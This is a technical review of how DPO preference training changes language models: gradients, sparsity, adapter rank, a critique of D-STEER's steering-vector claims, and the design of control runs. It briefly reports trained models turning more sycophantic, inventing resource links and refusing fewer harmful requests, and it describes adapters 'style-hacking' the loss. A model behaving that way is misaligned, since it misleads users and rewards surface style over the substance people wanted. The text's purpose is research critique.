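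Won and colleagues find that preference data for following instructions typically leads to the smoothing kind of update, probably because a good response has to meet many requirements at once. Learning such high-entropy information correlated with better open-ended instruction-following, while learning low-entropy information correlated with better answers to questions that require factual knowledge. On this account, preventing displacement helps when there is one right answer, and allowing it helps when there are many good responses. These correlations don't establish causation, and the theory assumes enough preference data to cover all possible responses, which no real dataset has.

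Whether a fall in the chosen response's probability is a problem also depends on where the response came from. Yuan and colleagues are most concerned about falls when the chosen responses are close to ideal, such as correct solutions or answers from a much stronger model. But even a strong model's answers may not be worth copying. The Olmo 3 developers found that further SFT on such answers made their model worse, and forcing the chosen log-probability up during DPO could have caused the same problem again.

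The refusal experiment is still the strongest evidence of harm, because the lost probability there went to responses that the training was meant to prevent. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO usually improves results. A fall in the chosen log-probability is a reason to sample from the model, especially on prompts that have a clearly wrong answer. If the samples remain correct and safe, raising the chosen log-probability may make the model worse.

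## Working out what the loss predicts about internal changes

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO changes a model's behavior without changing its beliefs. Their main evidence is that DPO shifts hidden states in nearly the same direction on every prompt. To judge how much this supports their conclusion, we need to know which internal changes the loss, the data and the architecture would produce anyway. We can predict several of these changes with a few lines of algebra.

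### Two single-token responses

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are one token each. As in the account of likelihood displacement, the log-probability gap is then $v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $v = W_w - W_l$ is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Applied to $h$ instead of the parameters, the earlier gradient formula gives

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$$

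Both β and $\sigma(-m)$ are positive, so lowering the loss means pushing $h$ along $v$. This requires only a linear output layer followed by a softmax, so it's true whatever the other layers compute.

However, each pair has its own $v$. If a dataset prefers "Yes" to "No" on half its prompts and "No" to "Yes" on the other half, the two halves push in opposite directions. A direction common to all prompts can arise only if the pairs share something, such as chosen responses that tend to begin with the same few words.

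Training also changes weights, and $h$ moves only as a result. A small gradient-descent step on pair $i$ moves the hidden state on any prompt $x$ by

$$\Delta h(x) = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\;J(x)\,J(x_i)^{\top} v_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of $h(x)$ with respect to the weights below the output layer. On the pair's own prompt, this movement never has a negative component along $v_i$. It can have large components in other directions too, and those depend on the network's existing weights.

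After DPO training, a model's hidden states project more strongly onto $v$ than they did before. This projection is the log-probability gap, so its increase shows only that training widened the gap.

### Longer responses

Now let the responses have many tokens and first differ at position $k$. The gap becomes

$$v_k \cdot h_k + \sum_{t>k} \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t>k} \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

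As in the account of shared endings, the terms before position $k$ cancel exactly, and so do their gradients. After position $k$, each response has its own hidden states and normalising terms, which don't cancel. At a later position in the chosen response, the push on the hidden state is along

$$W_{y_{w,t}} - \sum_z \pi(z)\,W_z$$

which points from the model's average output vector towards the vector of the actual token. In the rejected response the sign is reversed.

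*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) corrects D-STEER by noting that, for full responses, the formula $v \cdot h$ is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ, and that it doesn't imply a common direction when the pairs involve different tokens. If two 100-token responses differ from the second token on, the formula covers the second position but not the 98 positions after it in each response.

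Because of this cancellation, DPO may hardly change an opening that both responses share. If both begin with "Sure, here is", the final-layer hidden states that predict these words receive no gradient from the pair, however strong the preference. The words' probabilities can still change because other pairs, and later tokens in the same pair, change the same weights. But if a study finds little change in such openings, the cancellation can explain it without a special mechanism.

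### Sparse gradients

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a language model's weights. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use the cancellation to explain why DPO might do the same. Before any training, they computed $\beta(s_w - s_l)$ for pairs from UltraFeedback. This is the difference between the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, scaled by $\beta$. They measured how many of its entries were close to zero, and did the same for the SFT gradient, which uses only $s_w$.

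| Model | Near-zero entries, DPO | Near-zero entries, SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 91.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 94.8% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 92.1% | 13.6% |

Sasaki and Sato attribute the contrast to tokens that the two responses share. However, the gradients for shared tokens cancel exactly only in a shared opening, and for tokens shared later they are similar at best. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the effect may disappear when the responses have no overlap, but they didn't compare pairs with different amounts of overlap.

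The two vectors also differ in scale, because the DPO vector contains the factor β and the SFT vector doesn't. The paper states neither β nor the cut-off for "near zero". If the two gradients in a pair were unrelated, the entries of their difference would typically be about 1.4 times as large as those of one gradient, or about a seventh as large after multiplying by β = 0.1. With a fixed cut-off, many more entries would then count as near zero in the DPO vector than in the SFT vector, even if nothing had cancelled. Leaving out β and grouping the pairs by overlap would show how much of the sparsity comes from shared tokens.

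The same factor affects the paper's main comparison between tasks. Sasaki and Sato measured the inner product between the direction in which training on one task changes the weights and the average gradient of another task. This product was 11 to 35 times smaller under DPO than under SFT, but β = 0.1 alone would account for a factor of ten.

Comparing which weights have the largest gradients avoids this problem. Between the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the top 1% of GPT-2 Small's weights by gradient size overlapped by 18.9% for DPO and 54.9% for SFT. Subtraction probably explains much of this gap too. An SFT gradient includes everything needed to write a dialogue response, which both tasks require. DPO subtracts the gradient of one response from that of another, which leaves less of this shared part even when the responses have few words in common.

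The lower overlap seems useful in practice. When Sasaki and Sato added the weight changes from separate helpfulness and harmlessness runs on GPT-2 Medium, accuracy fell by 0.027 and 0.026 with DPO, compared with 0.110 and 0.102 with SFT.

The total change in the weights can be dense even if the gradient is sparse at the start of training, because it adds up gradients from many pairs, each of which may involve different weights. AdamW also rescales each weight's step, so a weight with tiny but consistent gradients can move almost as far as one with large gradients.

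Sasaki and Sato report a second kind of sparsity, in which a small share of pairs comes to drive much of the update. They added up each pair's factor $\sigma(-m)$ over training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 12% of the total after one epoch and 52% after three. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 11% to 44%. The gradient weight predicts this concentration on difficult pairs.

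### The rank of an adapter

The rank of LoRA's correction $\Delta W = BA$ can't exceed $r$, the number of columns in $B$. For $r = 1$, the matrices reduce to two vectors $b$ and $a$, and the correction to an input $z$ is

$$\Delta W z = (a \cdot z)\,b$$

A rank-1 adapter adds a fixed direction $b$ with a strength that depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, therefore describes it as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. If such an adapter adds a single direction after DPO, the cause is again LoRA.

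The cap applies separately to each matrix. With $r = 16$, the direct correction to a matrix's output lies in a space of at most 16 dimensions. But Jafari and colleagues point out that attention and the later layers make the combined effect more complex. A low-rank change to every matrix therefore doesn't guarantee that the final hidden states all shift in the same few directions.

Basu (2026), in *Low Stable-Rank Structure in LoRA-DPO Adapters on Pythia 70M–1B*, a small preprint, found adapters much simpler than the cap required. Stable rank measures how concentrated a matrix is. If its singular values (its strengths along a set of perpendicular directions) are $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, then

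$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Basu trained four sizes of Pythia on 2,000 examples from HH-RLHF with $r = 128$. The average stable rank was about 3.6 and didn't grow with model size.

DPO may use many more than three or four directions, because a matrix with one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.16 has the same stable rank as the DPO adapters. LoRA caps the rank at 128, which is too high to explain a stable rank this low. The preference loss probably doesn't explain it either, because adapters trained by ordinary language modelling on the chosen responses had about the same stable rank. Their leading directions also overlapped with those of the DPO adapters several times more than expected by chance.

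The low stable rank could come from the pretrained weights, the data or the short training run of 800 steps. The loss was still falling when training ended, and Basu saved no intermediate checkpoints. Stable rank was almost uncorrelated with the held-out margin, but five DPO checkpoints are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship. For now, the low stable rank is evidence about small Pythia models fine-tuned this way, and there is no reason to treat it as a property of DPO.

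### Whatever separates chosen from rejected

The loss doesn't include the reasons behind a label. Training can therefore lower it by making the model favor any property that occurs more often in chosen than in rejected responses, whether or not the judges cared about it.

Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones contain a bulleted list, independently within each pair, and nothing else distinguishes them. Only the chosen response has a list in 36% of pairs, and only the rejected response has one in 16%. The implicit reward that best fits these labels gives a list a bonus of log(0.36/0.16), about 0.81. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of writing a list are about 3,300 ($e^{8.1}$) times the reference model's. If the reference model used lists in 1% of its responses, the optimal policy would use them in 97%.

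Real training usually stops far short of this optimum, and the properties of actual responses are correlated. But the example shows how a modest imbalance in the data could produce a conspicuous tendency in the model's outputs. The same calculation applies to length, tone and flattery.

Bhalla and colleagues tested how well one can predict such changes from the dataset. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's supervised data and trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers. They grouped the autoencoder's features into clusters and measured how much more often each cluster was active in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Finally, they ran DPO and compared the model's own responses before and after.

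Across clusters, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, probably because some of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. This is strong evidence for the baseline prediction, at least on prompts like those in the training data. A claim about the mechanism behind a change in style therefore has to explain something that the difference between chosen and rejected responses doesn't.

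Some of the predicted changes were undesirable. Many chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model refused fewer harmful requests. It also became more likely to agree with speculative ideas in physics and to invent links to resources on sensitive topics.

The dataset was less useful for predicting how far a preference would spread. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit at a time: bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes. Most methods also reduced the other habits, which suggests that the model treats them partly as a single style. In another test, they removed examples that rewarded questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it.

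### Style in a trained adapter

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) examines what a preference-trained adapter relies on. Its method, feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL), freezes the language model and trains a small adapter to raise or lower the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer. The researchers trained adapters for Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it on UltraFeedback. Despite the method's name, they used the SimPO loss, so the results concern preference data more than DPO itself.

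A language model classified the features from their written descriptions. "Style" features covered formatting and punctuation, and "alignment" features covered ideas such as honesty and safety. With the adapter, the share of active features that were style features rose by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, while the share that were alignment features fell by 44% and 54%.

Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time. The table gives the resulting SimPO loss.

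| Model | Before training | Full adapter | Without style changes | Without alignment changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 6.99 | 2.58 | 5.12 | 2.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 6.09 | 2.46 | 3.21 | 2.67 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid 58% of the improvement, and switching off the alignment changes undid 1%. In the larger model the figures were 21% and 6%, so most of the improvement remained when either category alone was switched off. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and about 6 times as much in the larger one.

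Ferrao and colleagues call this style-hacking. If UltraFeedback's chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in style, the baseline prediction already covers it. The ablations also show that the adapter uses style features to lower the loss. They don't establish that an ordinary DPO model works the same way, because the adapter could act only at one layer and only through the autoencoder's features. The adapter also made the writing worse, and the larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. The feature labels were rough too, since the classifier agreed only moderately with people.

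### D-STEER's argument

Raina and colleagues argue that the DPO loss pushes hidden states along a preference vector, the difference between the output vectors of preferred and dispreferred tokens. They say this push is nearly the same for every prompt and leaves the organisation of the model's concepts intact. They conclude that DPO teaches a model what to say and that lasting alignment would need methods that change how a model represents and justifies its beliefs.

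Researchers trained Llama-2-7B with DPO at β = 1 on two dialogue datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, keeping the token embeddings fixed. For each held-out prompt, they computed the shift in the final-layer hidden state by subtracting the original model's state from the DPO model's. Most shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the mean shift. When the researchers put all the shifts into one matrix, the second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first.

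They also edited the hidden states directly. Adding the preference vector to the original model's states raised the alignment scores given by an automatic judge and reduced toxicity, up to the point where the responses began to drift from the prompt. Subtracting the mean shift from the DPO model's states removed the gains, and subtracting it at full strength made the model behave almost like the original.

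### What follows from the algebra

The DPO loss makes some of these results almost inevitable. Raina and colleagues report that DPO increased the projection of hidden states onto the preference vector, which is the same quantity as the log-probability gap. They also computed the gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state and found that it pointed in the same direction at every point, which the formula guarantees for a fixed pair of tokens.

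The argument goes wrong when it generalizes from one pair to all prompts. D-STEER uses "preference vector" for two different quantities: $v$, which depends on the two tokens, and the mean shift, which is an average over prompts. The paper doesn't measure the angle between them. The algebra predicts a push along each pair's own $v$, but not that the resulting shifts will be parallel.

The editing experiments are also less independent than they appear. Adding λ$v$ to a hidden state raises the log-probability gap between the two tokens by λ$\|v\|^2$, regardless of what DPO does. For subtraction, suppose the shifts all have the same length and a cosine of 0.94 with their mean direction. Removing the common part leaves each shift with only 34% of its length. The output layer computes token probabilities from the hidden state alone, so behaviour should return most of the way to the original. Any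 training that produced similarly parallel shifts would pass the same test.

### What the measurements add

The high cosines are a real finding, since the derivation does not guarantee them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions have a cosine close to zero. When a shift has a cosine of 0.94 with a single direction, that direction accounts for about 88% of the shift's squared length.

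The remaining 12% may still matter, because it would contain any differences between prompts, such as declining one request and answering another. If the second singular value is below a tenth of the first, this remainder must be spread over more than a dozen directions (assuming shifts of equal length).

The output layer is linear, so adding the same vector to every final-layer hidden state changes a given token's score by the same amount in every context. If DPO amounted to one constant shift of these states, it would work like a fixed list of bonuses and penalties for tokens. Comparing the changes in token scores across prompts and response positions would test this directly.

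Some features of the experiment make parallel shifts more likely. The measurement uses one hidden state per prompt, probably where the response begins, and many responses begin alike. Training started from a pretrained Llama-2-7B, so some of the shift may come from learning to answer as an assistant. The experiment also used β = 1, where a given margin requires a tenth of the change in the log-probability gap needed at the usual β = 0.1. This matters because a single vector may approximate a small change well but not a larger one.

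### Similar shifts from other objectives

D-STEER does not compare DPO with another kind of training, such as SFT on the same chosen responses. Work on other objectives gives some reason to expect that such training would produce a similar result. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied models that use facts scattered through their fine-tuning data to answer questions about something else. In many cases, LoRA fine-tuning had essentially added a constant steering vector, and training such a vector from scratch had the same effect.

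*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Steering vectors improved performance nearly as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all the combinations of model and dataset tested, and LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps. A nearly constant shift is therefore not specific to DPO.

Other experiments suggest that constant vectors aren't always enough for preference training. Basu used DPO to train only the bias terms of a Pythia model, which amounts to adding fixed vectors throughout the network. The loss fell from 0.693 to 0.660, while LoRA reached 0.487, so the biases achieved about 16% of LoRA's reduction. Ferrao and colleagues found that fixed steering vectors lowered the preference loss much less than an adapter that responds to the input.

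MetaSteer, by contrast, trains with the ordinary DPO loss. Jafari and colleagues pooled preference pairs for many different concepts, stated the desired concept in each input, and trained low-rank adapters on the attention matrices. The resulting shifts varied with the concept, and so did how closely they matched a standard linear steering vector. Because the preferred response in this dataset depends on the concept, one constant direction could not have worked for all the pairs. The number of directions after DPO therefore probably depends a great deal on how varied the preferences are.

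### What the geometry can say about belief

Raina and colleagues don't define belief in a way that their measurements could test. They list TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, among their metrics but report no scores on it. Their case depends on the assumption that a change confined to one direction must be shallow.

D-STEER's claim that DPO selects among existing behaviours and builds little that is new has some merit. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* assumes that a steering vector can amplify only features the network already has. Under that assumption, if one vector reproduced everything DPO does, the model would have been capable of the new behaviour before training, and D-STEER's claim would be right.

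But a model can switch between two positions that it already represents. If a network represented whether a statement is true along one direction, moving its hidden states along that direction would be a rank-one change of belief. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence that this can happen. Their models acted on the implications of what they had learned in contexts far from the training data, and in many cases a constant vector was enough to produce this behavior. So a low-rank shift can widely affect what a model treats as true.

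A high-rank shift wouldn't prove a change of belief either, because learning a different writing style for each kind of prompt might require many directions without changing any factual answers.

A direct test would start by asking the model factual questions before and after DPO, along with paraphrases and questions about what the answers imply, and checking whether any changes are consistent across them. It would also need a comparison run known to change beliefs, such as fine-tuning on documents that assert a false fact, with the resulting shifts measured by the same cosines and singular values. If that run also produced nearly parallel shifts, the geometry couldn't distinguish a change in belief from a change in behaviour.

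## Choosing comparison runs

D-STEER compared its DPO models only with the models they started from. The difference between the two includes the effects of the preference labels, further training on dialogue, the style of the chosen responses, the particular loss, and chance. Separating these effects requires extra runs that each change one part of the training recipe.

| Comparison run | What it changes | Explanation it can rule out |
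|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A coin flip decides which response counts as chosen | Any training on these responses has the effect |
| Reversed labels | The chosen and rejected responses swap places | The effect doesn't depend on which response was preferred |
| SFT on the chosen responses | The rejected responses and DPO's weight disappear | The chosen text alone is enough |
| Another pairwise loss on the same pairs | The weight given to each pair, and sometimes more | The effect is specific to DPO's loss |
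| Several random seeds | The order of the data and other random choices | The effect is an accident of one run |
| Full fine-tuning beside LoRA | All weights can change | The effect comes from the adapter |

### Shuffled and reversed labels

When coin flips decide the labels, half of them are wrong on average. The earlier formula for the resting margin under label noise, log((1 − ε)/ε), gives zero in this case, so a model that learns only general patterns should keep a margin near zero on held-out pairs. It may still memorise individual labels, which moves its weights and raises its training margins. If an internal change is about as large after this run as after ordinary DPO, a consistent preference isn't needed to produce it. If the change is absent, the shuffled run may have moved the model less overall. Comparing the two runs' KL divergence from the reference model can test this before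 attributing the difference to the labels.

A run with reversed labels gives a more precise prediction. Because every margin starts at zero, swapping the preferred and rejected responses exactly reverses the first gradient. Small early changes in any smooth internal measurement should therefore reverse too. Later, the changes in the two runs stop being opposites, partly because the reversed run is trained to prefer the worse responses.

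Suppose the average activation along some direction rises by 5 after ordinary DPO and falls by 3 after DPO with reversed labels. Half the difference between these changes, 4, is the effect that depends on the labels, and their average, 1, is the effect common to both runs. In the sycophancy experiment from the introduction, training on the original labels raised the sycophancy rate and training on reversed labels lowered it, so extra training alone can't explain the results.

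### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses

DPO may change a model mainly because it trains on good answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give strong reasons to check this. They started from an SFT-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, collected five responses to each prompt, and ranked them with a separate reward model.

One experiment varied the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses roughly constant. Better chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 points when the gap was small and by 8.7 points when it was large. Keeping the chosen responses fixed and widening the gap with worse rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

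They also prove that one kind of online DPO is close to SFT. The chosen responses stay fixed, and the current policy writes the rejected ones. For small margins the weight σ(−*m*) is about 1/2 − *m*/4. The constant part multiplies the rejected response's gradient by the same number every time, and the average gradient of a model's log-probability over its own responses is zero, because the probabilities must always sum to one. The downward push therefore cancels on average. What remains is approximately

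$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left[-\,\mathbb{E}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss, and the second is a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Pan and colleagues state the condition as a small β, but the approximation is accurate only when margins are small too. At a margin of 1, the true weight is 0.27 and the approximation gives 0.25. At 2.5, the true weight is 0.08 and the approximation gives −0.13, which has the wrong sign. The proof also assumes that rejected responses are freshly sampled from the policy, so it doesn't cover ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

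Their results on UltraFeedback, averaged over three seeds, allow a comparison of all three kinds of training with the same chosen responses.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 62.1 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 61.6 |
| Online DPO, rejected responses from the policy | 37.6 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
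| DPO on fixed pairs, best against worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 64.8 |

SFT and online DPO perform similarly on every test, as the theory predicts. On AlpacaEval, SFT also achieves 97% of the gain from DPO on fixed pairs, so a study that used only this test would attribute almost none of the gain to the preference signal. But SFT achieves only two thirds of the gain on TruthfulQA, and none of it on IFEval and MMLU. The rejected responses may therefore matter more than the paper's emphasis on the chosen ones suggests.

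The close match on AlpacaEval may not generalise, because SFT on a strong model's answers didn't reproduce DPO's effects in the Olmo 3 or sycophancy experiments. Pan and colleagues' starting model had much to gain from imitating the best responses, which won't be true of every model.

If SFT and DPO produce different results, the rejected responses may not be the reason. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists two relevant differences between SFT and DPO on a fixed dataset. DPO pushes down the probability of some responses, and it adapts the strength of the update to each response. An intermediate run that keeps DPO's adaptive weight but drops the rejected response's gradient can separate the effects of these two differences.

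### Changing the loss

Losses that depend on a pair only through its margin all push the parameters in the same direction for that pair, towards the chosen response's gradient and away from the rejected one's, and differ only in the weight. IPO and conservative DPO, which *VPO* (2024) describes as responses to DPO's unbounded margins, are therefore fairly clean replacements for DPO. If an internal change also appears with IPO, DPO's logistic loss isn't necessary for it. IPO's target margin is 1/2, so the natural comparison is with an early DPO checkpoint that has the same margin.

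Other replacements change more. SimPO's averaging over tokens changes the direction of the gradient for a pair whose responses differ in length. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) compares the odds of the two responses, but *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that ORPO also adds an SFT term and uses no reference model. A difference in results between DPO and ORPO could come from any of these changes.

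PPO also changes the data, because it trains on the policy's own responses, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out. This matters for interpreting the comparison in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (2025), which Wang, Wang and colleagues have since retitled and revised. They asked whether each training step moves a model towards the responses it will eventually give.

To find out, they trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to a separate set of prompts. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and computed the dot product of the gradient of the training loss and the gradient of the negative log-probability of those answers. A positive value means that a small training step makes the final answers more likely. With Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the dot product stayed clearly positive throughout DPO. In PPO it was slightly negative and close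 to zero, both for Pythia and for Qwen3-1.7B. PPO's gradients weren't small, so most of the movement was at right angles to the direction that makes the final answers more likely.

Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO behaves like supervised learning with a stable target, while PPO explores. Their measurements fit this description, but we would also expect a stable target from training repeatedly on the same pairs. Running DPO on freshly sampled pairs would show how much of the contrast comes from the data and how much from the loss.

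They also separated the two halves of the DPO gradient. On prompts unlike the training data, the push towards chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers, and the push away from rejected responses worked against it. Later this reversed. Removing either push while it worked against the final answers lowered the win rate, so both were useful even then. An SFT control could therefore resemble DPO early in training and diverge later, which is a good reason to compare several checkpoints.

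### Seeds and adapters

One run per method can't show that the method caused a difference. In the experiments on margin growth, DPO's log-probability gap varied more than tenfold between runs that differed only in random seed.

Even a few repetitions with different seeds help. With three DPO runs and three control runs, there are 20 possibilities for which three of the six results come from DPO, so if the method makes no difference, the DPO runs will have the three highest results only 5% of the time. With two runs of each, the DPO runs will have the two highest results 17% of the time. The seed should change everything random in training, including the order of the pairs and, with LoRA, the adapter's initial values. Repeating only the evaluation, or refitting a probe on the same model, measures a different source of error.

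Any claim about the rank or location of weight changes requires full fine-tuning. LoRA caps the rank, and many LoRA recipes train only the attention matrices. The MLP weights then stay exactly the same, so finding them unchanged after DPO is not evidence about DPO. Full fine-tuning and LoRA also usually need different learning rates, so their weights are unlikely to have moved equally far after the same number of steps.

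### What to match

Two runs can have the same number of steps, margin or KL divergence from the reference model, but rarely all three. In the following example, with invented figures, DPO and a second pairwise loss both reduce the accuracy of a linear probe.

| Run | Step | Held-out margin | KL divergence | Fall in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 200 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 points |
| DPO | 500 | 2.5 | 12 | 5 points |
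| Second loss | 500 | 1.0 | 6 | 2 points |

By step 500, DPO has learned the preference faster than the other run, which could entirely explain why it seems to have damaged the representation more than twice as much. When both runs have a margin of 1.0, the probe's score has dropped by 2 points in each.

Matching on KL divergence gives a third answer. DPO reaches a divergence of 6 between its two checkpoints. By interpolation, its fall at that point is about 2.8 points, compared with 2 points for the second loss. The right comparison depends on the claim. Matching on steps suits claims about the result of a given recipe, matching on margin suits claims about the side effects of learning a preference to a given degree, and matching on KL divergence suits claims about the effects of moving the policy a given distance.

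Margins are comparable only when computed on the same held-out pairs, with the same reference model and the same β. We can compute this margin even for SimPO or SFT runs, which don't use it in training. But SFT on the chosen responses often makes similar rejected responses more likely too, so its margin may never reach DPO's. Matching the runs on KL divergence is then more practical. A run trained on shuffled labels should have a held-out margin near zero, so we can match it only on steps or KL divergence.

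If two runs have equal margins but differ internally, likelihood displacement in one of them could explain the difference. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that two policies can improve the same objective while redistributing probability very differently. The comparison should therefore include the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses.

Matching can also hide a real effect. If the claim is that some component of the network helps DPO learn faster, comparing runs at equal margins removes the difference being tested. Plotting the measurement against steps, margin and KL divergence over both full runs avoids having to choose one quantity to match on in advance.

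### Six methods on three model families

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal effects of PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. Sinha, Garg and colleagues used LoRA to train instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B models on versions of UltraFeedback.

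The linear probes predicted which response was preferred from the difference between the hidden states at the end of the chosen and rejected responses. According to an appendix, the hidden states were taken at the end of the prompt, but the two would be identical there. The table gives each model's probe accuracy at its best layer.

| Model | Start | DPO | SimPO | PPO | ORPO | GRPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
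| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.9% | 81.8% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 78.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 85.4% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

DPO lowered probe accuracy by about 4 points in Llama and Qwen and left it unchanged in SmolLM. With 10,000 pairs, the probe's sampling error is well below one point, so the two falls are probably real for these particular models. But the paper doesn't report how much probe accuracy varies across training seeds, so we can't tell how often another DPO run would produce the same fall.

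The comparison of DPO with SimPO is the best controlled, because both used the same dataset, learning rate and batch size. But Sinha and colleagues don't report margins or KL divergences. Probe accuracy after SimPO is within 0.2 points of the starting model's in all three families, and the simplest explanation is that SimPO barely changed the models. If so, DPO at an equally small KL divergence might also have left probe accuracy unchanged.

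Comparisons with the other methods are weaker. KTO, GRPO and PPO used different variants of the dataset, and the pairs for the probes came from "the corresponding UltraFeedback data split", so they may have differed too. This could explain part of KTO's high accuracy. It is less likely to explain GRPO's result, because PPO used the same variant and stayed at the baseline. ORPO used ten times DPO's learning rate, which badly damaged the Llama model. Its score on MT-Bench (a test of conversation and reasoning) fell from 6.33 to 2.12, and the damage may also have lowered its probe accuracy.

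Sinha and colleagues then looked for features that might explain these differences. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each starting model, picked its most active feature, and measured that feature after each kind of training. ORPO greatly reduced its activation in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. One feature per family is a narrow basis for a general claim. The reported settings also raise doubts about the autoencoders. Training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048 gives about 98 steps, fewer than the 100 specified for learning-rate warmup. Feature indices also run as high as 15132, although the dictionary is said to contain only 4,096 features.

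Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders to compare each model directly before and after training. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared set of features, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. Training has rotated a feature if its two vectors point in different directions, and has weakened it if the trained model's vector is much shorter. Most features were shared after every method. They report that DPO rotated many of these shared features and that ORPO weakened them, and they think these changes made the preference harder to decode.

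The crosscoders are only suggestive evidence for this account. At least 94% of their features were inactive by the end of training, and they covered different layers for different methods. In Llama, for example, the DPO crosscoder covered layers 12 to 14 and the SimPO crosscoder covered layers 10 to 12. Differences that appear to come from the losses could therefore come from the choice of layers.

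The paper's broader explanation is that directly optimising pairwise differences in log-probability harms the representation, while improving a policy iteratively doesn't. The paper classes SimPO as an iterative method, but SimPO also optimises a pairwise difference on a fixed dataset. If the difference between DPO and SimPO remains after the runs are matched, the reference model, length normalisation or weighting would be better candidates for its cause.

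Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that models of 3 to 4 billion parameters may not represent larger ones, and that their methods describe changes without testing causes. A probe could become less accurate even if the model still tells good responses from bad as well as before, because the information may have moved into a form that a linear classifier can't read, or the model may never have used it. The study offers a useful hypothesis about DPO on two model families, and a matched comparison with several seeds and full fine-tuning could test it.

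### Training towards a known target

Preference datasets usually reward many things at once, so it is hard to predict what should change inside the model. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the target themselves. They used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five.

They had already found a direction in the model's activations that tracks whether its current approach is likely to succeed. They built it from 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, subtracting the average activation before the assistant satisfies the rule from the average after. Steering along this direction made Qwen express more confidence in its mathematics answers and backtrack less, so the direction had a known effect before any DPO training.

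The prediction was that a model's preferred word would move up this axis. Before training, the preferred word had the highest value on its list in 21% of trials, which is about chance. After training, the average across the 50 models was 36.2%. In ten more models trained with the chosen and rejected words swapped, the share of trials in which the avoided word had the lowest value rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

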